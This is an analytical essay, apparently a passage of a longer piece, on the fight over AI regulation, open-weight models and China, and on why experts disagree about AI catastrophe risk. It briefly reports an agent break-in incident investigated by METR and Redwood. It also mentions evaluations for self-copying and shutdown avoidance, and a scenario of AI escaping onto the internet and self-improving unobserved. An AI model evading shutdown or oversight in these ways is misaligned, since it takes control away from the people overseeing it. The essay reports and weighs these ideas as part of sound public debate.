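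Andreessen also suspects many of the Baptists, because universities and think tanks pay them to study the dangers of AI. By the same reasoning, nobody could trust a bridge inspector who reports a crack, since inspectors are also paid to look for danger.

### Huang, Sacks and Baker against Amodei

In the summer of 2025, Amodei was already arguing with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. An interviewer asked Amodei about the claim, attributed to Huang, that Amodei thought only he could build AI safely and therefore wanted to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Nvidia responded by accusing him of lobbying for regulatory capture against open source.

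That October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that signs of situational awareness in AI systems came from something complex that people could neither fully explain nor predict. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

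Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said safety groups were using California to impose laws on the whole country. One state's law can affect everyone, because a company is unlikely to keep one safety policy for California and another for Texas. But that is a reason to pass a federal law, which Amodei says he would prefer.

Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because it came with no federal alternative. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

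The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that an Anthropic executive called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Baker replied that several serious people in Silicon Valley believed it and that it fitted Amodei's public messages. Their belief isn't evidence that Amodei made the remark, though it may explain why the story spread.

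Sacks objected that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He said models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that big chains probably find the paperwork easier, but said the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a frontier AI company costs much more to start than a restaurant. Only a few companies build frontier models, so losing one to regulation would reduce choice more than losing one restaurant.

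Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. He compared good regulation to a court, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects vulnerable people better than a mob does. His analogy works only if regulators publish clear standards and companies can appeal. American officials delayed several models in 2026 under few published rules, so their decisions didn't yet resemble a court's.

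### Who backed the rules, and who would pay for them?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI bill. According to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support its weaker successor, SB 53. If large AI companies saw regulation as a way to shut out competitors, most of them should have welcomed it.

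This counts against the idea of an industry plot, but Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive. It already published a safety policy, so SB 53 required less new work from it than from a company without one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has also since called for mandatory national rules; these could be cheaper for it to follow than many different state laws.

Compliance costs can favour large companies even if those companies had no part in writing the rules. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its annual revenue, which was running at about $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn relays. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 1%, and a startup with $20 million would pay 25%.

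SB 53 largely avoids the last problem, because its main duties apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of this exemption. Smaller developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about the model, though few small companies could afford to train such a model. Amodei therefore overstates the exemption slightly when he says that smaller companies are completely exempt.

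The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in as revenue in eight minutes. The law therefore looks too light to keep many competitors out, and the fine may be too small to stop a rich company from breaking it.

Compulsory testing would cost more. In response, Amodei proposes testing the leading models most strictly and letting companies that are behind catch up under lighter rules. He would also like governments to carry out pacing in a way that slows the leaders without restricting their challengers. Both policies would reduce Anthropic's advantage if officials applied them as he describes.

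Delay is expensive for leading companies because, as Dean Ball points out (quoted in Willison 2026), they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of it. A company would profit from such a review only if the review delayed its rivals even more.

Lighter rules for challengers create a safety problem, though. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is no safer if its developer trails the leading companies. Regulators could raise the threshold for testing as the leading models improve, but they would stop testing models with abilities that had alarmed them a year earlier. If they kept the threshold fixed, more and more challengers would have to pay for tests. Governments could ease this conflict by paying for smaller companies' tests.

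### Does a motive make a warning false?

A company that profits from fear has a reason to exaggerate, but the danger may still be real. A standard rule of probability shows how much its warning should change a listener's mind:

new odds of danger = old odds × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

Suppose a company would warn the public 95% of the time if AI were dangerous and 90% of the time if it weren't, because warnings help its lobbying. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AI is dangerous should raise that estimate only to about 10.5% after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from a person with nothing to gain, who would give it 60% of the time if AI were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, the estimate should rise from 10% to 40%. The company's warning is very weak evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate.

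A speaker's motives matter less when outsiders can check the facts, as METR and Redwood's unpaid investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in.

A speaker's record also helps in judging a warning. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for about nine months because it feared misuse. It later reported no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release. GPT-2 was far weaker than current systems, but the episode is a fair reason to ask for evidence beyond a prediction when an AI company says its model is dangerous.

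Sacks's critics also pointed out that his accusation served accelerationists. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the claim that safety talk was merely a commercial tactic a convenient line for them. Many people who make that claim have money at stake themselves.

In 2023 Andreessen's firm led a funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. The critic Alan Jacobs complains that Andreessen questions safety researchers' pay without asking how much money he himself would make if AI succeeds. Baker's investment firm, Atreides Management, signed a letter against restricting open-weight models. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Huang's company sells the chips that companies use to train and run AI.

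Liability gives investors another reason to oppose some rules. If courts made developers pay for misuse of their models, as Vitalik Buterin suggests, investors in those developers would lose money.

Anthropic's defenders have interests too. When the investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", he disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. AI executives also don't always profit from alarm. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei and Sam Altman have both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

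Amodei denies that he or any other AI leader is the main cause of the public's distrust. He thinks people have distrusted companies and governments for decades, and that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive. He told his critics to complain instead that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

### Who should hold the most powerful models?

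Sacks considers frontier AI too powerful to centralise, and says that Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute. Baker makes a similar case to Sacks's and, according to Webull, cites Mark Zuckerberg's warning about extreme concentration of AI power. If a government licensed only three companies, they could raise prices or refuse customers, and a future government could pressure all three at once. Open-weight models would give people an alternative, because anyone with suitable hardware could run them without permission.

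In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including with sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American ones. On 24 July, Huang shared an open letter against restrictions in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. OpenAI and Google had signed after first holding back, but Anthropic had not.

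Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let startups, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier. Its signatories accept that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that when there are only a few closed models, one failure affects everybody. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use.

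Anthropic replied three days later in a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about terrorists or criminals, but admits that it would protect companies like his from competition. He wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

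Amodei disagrees with the signatories about defence. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years even if governments moved as fast as they did on Covid vaccines. The letter's argument fits software better, because a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. Amodei says only that attackers seem at least as likely to benefit as defenders, and he wants tests to settle the question.

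A testing rule could still act as a ban on the most capable open models. Suppose a closed model and an open model contain the same information about dangerous viruses. The closed model's developer can pass a safety test by adding filters and watching for suspicious users, but the open model may fail because users can remove its filters. These results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would also help companies that sell closed models. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched ways to train models in separate modules, which might make open models safer, so that fewer would fail such a test.

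Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because models improve as developers use more computing power. He says open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. He is right that a free model doesn't give a university the means to train its successor. But a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers gains independence, because no supplier can switch the model off or raise its price.

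The London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Hugging Face break-in involved no open-weight model. Keeping weights private therefore isn't enough to prevent an accident. But OpenAI could stop its agents and change its safeguards once it understood what had happened. If the weights had been public, nobody could have recalled the model from thousands of private computers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports embedded evaluators and pacing development enough to get alignment right, but he warns that oversight must not become concentrated in a handful of companies. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, also wants independent evaluation, and he objects to restrictions that let the leading companies control the frontier. Both men have interests in the outcome. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and rents out computers that many customers use to run other developers'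 models, while Dorsey's company Block signed the open-weights letter.

Nadella's warning applies to one idea that Amodei supports, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, and the brokers pay for it. An AI version could hire experts faster than a government agency, but it could also favour the few companies that provided most of its budget, unless outsiders controlled its money and appointments.

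Government control can concentrate power too. Kahn reports that American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 were part of the reason British officials began assessing what would happen if Britain lost access to American frontier models. A domestic open-weight model would reduce that risk even if it were somewhat weaker than the American ones.

### If America slows down

Andreessen considers a Chinese victory the greatest single risk of AI. He argues that China's rulers see AI as a tool for controlling people and intend to export it. Sacks said in 2025 that China was the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

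Huang's position is less absolute. He has said that a company should slow down if it thinks its own systems are becoming uncontrollable, but he thinks predictions of an AI apocalypse have little basis in science. He believes the United States can lead in AI and be safe. He also opposed limits on selling chips to China. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

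How much a delay would cost depends on how the country behind makes progress. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and delays its models by *d* months, and the follower gets a share *f* of its progress from studying or copying the leader's models. The lead that remains is roughly

*L* − *d*(1 − *f*)

If a leader six months ahead delays for three months, it keeps a three-month lead over a follower that works entirely alone. If half the follower's progress comes from the leader's models, the leader keeps four and a half months, because the follower has less to copy during the delay.

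Copying may do a great deal to help Chinese developers keep up with American ones. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models. The accusation serves Anthropic's interests. The open-weights letter's signatories reply that distillation is also an ordinary way to improve and test models, and they want lawmakers to target unlawful copying without restricting the whole technique.

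Amodei would protect the American lead mainly by controlling chips. He argues that China makes too few of its own to build more powerful models than the United States. That lead would give American developers room to slow down. Kimi K3 makes it harder to believe that the ability to compete depends on chips alone, though catching up with an existing model is easier than building a better one first.

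These views also match the companies' financial interests. Tighter chip controls cost Nvidia sales but cost Anthropic much less, and a crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic from cheap imitators. But Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Better evidence would come from China's chip production and the performance of models trained without American chips.

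Mishcon de Reya objects that keeping powerful AI from China may be sensible American policy but "is not a safety argument". The objection is fair if American developers use their lead only to build stronger systems faster. For the lead to help with safety, they would have to use some of it for safety work.

Sacks says China won't adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling doesn't slow the training of frontier models, however, so his example doesn't show that China would accept limits on the pace of AI development. Kahn also notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

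China's foreign ministry didn't welcome the calls for pacing. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Amodei had asked for international coordination, but he had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted to keep China short of chips. An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as a request for China to stay behind.

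An agreement is more likely where both countries gain from it. Amodei thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten its own people. He accepts that safety testing would have to be global to work, so his plan requires countries to cooperate at least on testing.

Verifying compliance is the harder part. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles, and AI inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre and measure its electricity use. But they couldn't tell from the chips alone whether a company was training a more powerful model or serving customers. John Strand, a security specialist quoted by TechRadar, compares the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals at least had to start talking about limits once the consequences became serious enough.

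### Telling a captured rule from a useful one

A company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. The aviation companies that lobbied for federal certification in the 1920s helped make flying safer, because their interests happened to match the public's. The table lists who stands to benefit from measures that each side supports.

| Policy | Who could profit | What would suggest that the public benefits |
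|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Companies that already have one | Outsiders use them to find faults, and companies fix the faults |
| Testing before release | Developers of closed models | Dangerous models from leading companies fail as well as challengers' models |
| A crackdown on distillation | Anthropic and other companies whose models rivals copy | Copying spreads dangerous abilities that the original safeguards had blocked |
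| Controls on chip exports | American AI developers, and chipmakers in China | China's most capable models fall further behind, and American developers use the time for safety work |
| No limits on open weights | Chipmakers, cloud companies and investors in open models | Defenders find and repair more flaws than attackers exploit |

Regulators could collect and publish much of this evidence, including how long each model waited for approval, what testing cost its developer, and why it passed or failed. The charge of capture would be much stronger if challengers waited longer or failed more often than leading companies with equally dangerous models. Finding serious faults in the leading companies' models, and requiring repairs before release, would make the charge much weaker.

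## Why do informed people disagree?

Financial interests can't fully explain the dispute, because people with nothing to sell also disagree about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Vitalik Buterin at 10% and Yann LeCun below 0.01%.

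Some of that gap comes from wording. Some people estimate the chance of extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human power, and their time frames differ. Many also treat their numbers as guesses. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned the same month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another could take it to mean 30%.

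### What researchers answer when the question is the same

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking how likely they think future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, the median answer was 5% and the average 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and an average of 18.3% for the latest round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

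The median doubled, but the average rose by just two points. The doubling exaggerates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers and only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a few of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have been lower. The spread of answers matters more for understanding the dispute, since 26% of respondents gave at least 25% while almost half gave less than 10%.

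AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them qualified for the analysis. Staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Everyone answered well before the agent incidents of 2026. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply, but that kind of self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI gave a median of about 50% before it started, although the question was slightly different and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey.

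Question wording makes a big difference to forecasts, even within one survey. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected a 50% chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts instead asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to read much into small differences between estimates of catastrophe.

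Researchers can also be hopeful and worried at once. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk within five years. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least about one in eight must have held both views. The poll is too small to be precise, but it is a reason not to treat every researcher as a member of one camp.

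### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons behind people's probability estimates in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026.

The researchers used language models for most of the work. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. For existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. They judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for conflicting premises and marked some of the conflicts as root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

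| Type of premise | Example from the interviews | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | New technologies have always prompted countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
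| Definition | A claim that nobody can test isn't science | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-fifths of the premises but two-thirds of the root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists differ mostly about how AI will develop and what it will do, and much less about what they want. The method can detect conflicts over values. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for 29.6% of root disagreements, often because speakers differed over whether a friendship with a machine is worth having.

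#### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy appeared in separate episodes, so neither was answering the other. LeCun concluded that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI and that developers can manage them by improving systems step by step. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than an engineer can build a perpetual motion machine.

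The models found seven clashes between the two arguments and classed three as roots:

1. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually, so that developers can add safeguards at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep learning, eventually modify themselves, and come into contact with malicious people.
2. LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.
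3. LeCun points out that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks this history offers no comfort about a failure that people can't recover from.

In the models' analysis, the other four disagreements come from the first root cause. They are about whether step-by-step safeguards can last, whether developers can reliably build in obedience, whether better AI is also safer AI, and whether a jet engine or a perpetual motion machine is the better comparison.

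This breakdown is helpful, but some of its divisions look doubtful. Yampolskiy relies on the premise that there is no second chance in both the second and third roots, so they could count as one disagreement about whether people would survive the first serious failure. Agreeing that progress will be gradual also might not settle the four clashes that supposedly depend on it. Yampolskiy argues that a safe superintelligence would need software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and slow progress wouldn't make that any easier.

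Their conclusions may not contradict each other. LeCun could accept that permanent control of AI cannot be guaranteed and still think the remaining risk is small, just as an engineer can accept that any aircraft could crash and still call flying safe. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but in that case they would partly disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

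#### What the method may miss

Koçak and colleagues also compared Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky and found that they disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about the future. Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are inconsistent and make no testable predictions. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the five types of premise don't include a separate category for disagreement about evidence, so the percentages probably understate its importance.

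The low figure for facts also needs careful interpretation. Speakers often choose facts because nobody disputes them. For instance, Yampolskiy mentions that perpetual motion is impossible, and LeCun presumably agrees. Such premises raise the share of facts in the arguments without adding any disagreement, so the two sides could still disagree about the few facts that matter most.

The result for values also depends on which clashes one counts, because values are clearly less common than expected only among the roots. Koçak and colleagues say that their conclusions stay the same if they count every clash, including those that follow from a root. But values then fall only 0.5 percentage points below their share of premises, with an uncertainty range from 3.0 points below to 2.2 above.

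Two doctoral students checked whether the models had properly extracted 200 arguments from summaries, and accepted 196 without reservation. That result doesn't show that the models classified the disagreements correctly. The study also covers only the guests of one podcast, and people who are willing to talk about AI for three hours may rely on causal claims and forecasts more than a legislator or a voter would.

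### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an experiment in which people had to answer the best objection to their views, something podcast guests rarely have to do. FRI describes the experiment in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the paper in 2025.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, AI experts in an earlier FRI tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. For the new project, FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at the charity Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the 11 skeptics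 were superforecasters.

The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and talking on video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The table shows their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

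| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence was partly due to events outside the project. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The remaining difference is large enough to change which safety measures seem worthwhile. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.38 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. Someone who puts the entire risk at 0.12% would think no delay could do that, whereas someone who puts it at 20% would need the delay to remove only about a fiftieth of the risk. But several skeptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One called even a 1% risk high, and another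 thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying just as they would to a 25% chance.

#### The best crux

FRI asked the participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, preferably ones that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the pair of participants FRI used as its benchmark, the answer would on average narrow the gap between them by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

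An invented example shows why such an important question would do so little.

| Person | Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk if they don't | Risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The skeptic's and the worried person's estimates differ by 24.9 points today. If the evaluators find the capabilities, the skeptic's estimate triples, but the gap grows to 26.7 points because the worried person's estimate rises by more points. If the evaluators find nothing by 2030, the gap shrinks to about 22 points. If the chance of a finding is 40%, halfway between their two forecasts, the average gap afterwards is 23.9 points, only 4% smaller than today's.

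A question can be important to both people without narrowing the gap between their estimates. On average, answering it narrows the gap only if they expect different answers. If both thought a finding had a 40% chance and that was the true chance, each person's estimate afterwards would on average equal their estimate today, so the average gap would not change.

The events of 2026 are relevant to this disagreement but don't settle it. Many skeptics had said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them and that they would change their minds if AI showed dangerous behaviour in the real world. Those skeptics should take the Hugging Face break-in seriously. But the investigators from METR and Redwood were reconstructing an incident, not testing whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. Some of the agents even ended their own runs instead of avoiding shutdown.

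The incident also doesn't directly measure whether the groups have moved closer. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the leader of a safety team at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. That statement can't show a change of mind without an earlier estimate from the same person. Asking FRI's 22 participants again would be much more informative.

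People can also draw different lessons from the same event. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when governments would start restricting the release of AI models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and so expected restrictions early. Others thought voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. Both readings are reasonable, so more news of this kind may not produce agreement.

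#### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of them was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the skeptics. Because FRI changed both the deadline and the list of disasters, it is unclear from this result alone how much the longer period narrowed the gap.

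Other answers suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics thought that some tasks would still need people, that killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to danger.

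A skeptic of this kind isn't necessarily against safety work. If AI takes power in 2450, researchers have centuries to learn how to control it, and slowing development today would achieve little. Much of the work has to happen now if AI takes power in 2045 instead.

### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Most were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. The answers tended to form two clusters.

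People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. They tend to expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to worry about catastrophic risks.

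Many experts don't fit neatly into either cluster. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other. Only 17% said that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. On average, people in industry rejected that statement slightly more firmly than safety researchers did.

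Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In his survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like survival and resources. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that figure shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, but according to his detailed results, 21% knew it at least fairly well.)

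The correlation also doesn't show whether reading about safety makes people worried or worried people read more about safety. Field tested the first possibility by giving participants one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, including a piece by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None clearly changed people's views. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but FRI's experiment was much more demanding, and its skeptics still barely changed their views, even though they could summarise the other side's case well. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain their doubt, though it may explain some of the doubt among busy machine-learning researchers.

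Field's sample is small, and about 90% of the people he emailed didn't take part. Only 87 participants reached the last third of the survey. The averages he reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people. He recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. Such a small group, drawn mostly from one programme, can't reliably represent a whole field. His finding that opinions form two clusters is therefore more believable than his exact figures for how far apart the professions are.

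### The same curve, two histories

Fisher and Severini attribute the dispute to different beliefs about history. They divide people into transformationalists, who think AGI is coming and will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. The two groups disagree on three questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge of today's AI can't settle any of these questions.

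The third question has divided Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis for two decades. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the record of technology, and Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. A standard equation for an S-curve shows why the data leave room for both:

growth rate = *r*(1 − *x*/*K*)

Here *x* is the present level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. When *x* is 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 95% of its initial value, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. The curve is easy to recognise only once it has begun to bend, so until then two people can agree on every measurement and still make very different forecasts.

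Forecasts of runaway growth and forecasts of levelling off have both failed before, so neither side has a proven method that it can simply apply to AI. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but Fisher and Severini put American use at around 92%.

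Economists have added a more concrete reason for doubt, which is that research is becoming less productive. Fisher and Severini cite one estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society would have to double its research effort in that time to keep making discoveries at the same rate. This supports the skeptics if AI only modestly helps human scientists. But if AI can do the research itself, it could supply the extra effort many times over, so the estimate doesn't settle the disagreement until people know how well AI can do research.

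Fisher and Severini make a good case that people's forecasts depend on assumptions about history, though they offer no measurements. They deliberately leave aside whether AI will be good or bad, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both transformationalists as Fisher and Severini use the term. Their account therefore helps explain why some people dismiss the whole subject, but not why two people who both expect superintelligence disagree about whether it needs safety measures.

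### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The best-supported conclusion is that forecasts and causal beliefs matter more than basic values in arguments about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues found this in public interviews, and FRI reached a similar view after weeks of direct debate, which gave participants plenty of time to raise unstated values. The agreement is more convincing because the two projects used very different methods. The conclusion doesn't apply to everyone, though. Larry Page and the founders of effective accelerationism have defended a future in which machines succeed people, and someone appalled by that future disagrees with them about values even if they agree on every forecast.

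Forecasts and causal beliefs are much harder to separate. LeCun predicts gradual progress partly because of his view of how people build AI, and if that view changed, his prediction might too. Whether the models label a premise a forecast or a causal claim can depend on how the speaker phrased it. There is clearer evidence for separating short-term forecasts from long-term ones. FRI's questions about events before 2030 explained little of the gap, while the answers of 2045 and 2450 show a huge difference over what happens later.

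Worldview plausibly explains that difference. FRI's skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. If each of five steps in an argument has an 80% chance of being right, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is 33%. A skeptic may discount the argument for that reason, while a worried reader may find 33% alarming, especially if there are other routes to the same disaster.

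Still, "worldview" can become another name for the beliefs it is supposed to explain. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure it separately, for example by asking the same people about nuclear energy or pandemics and checking whether their answers predict their views on AI. FRI proposes research on whether the disagreement over theoretical arguments also appears in other debates.

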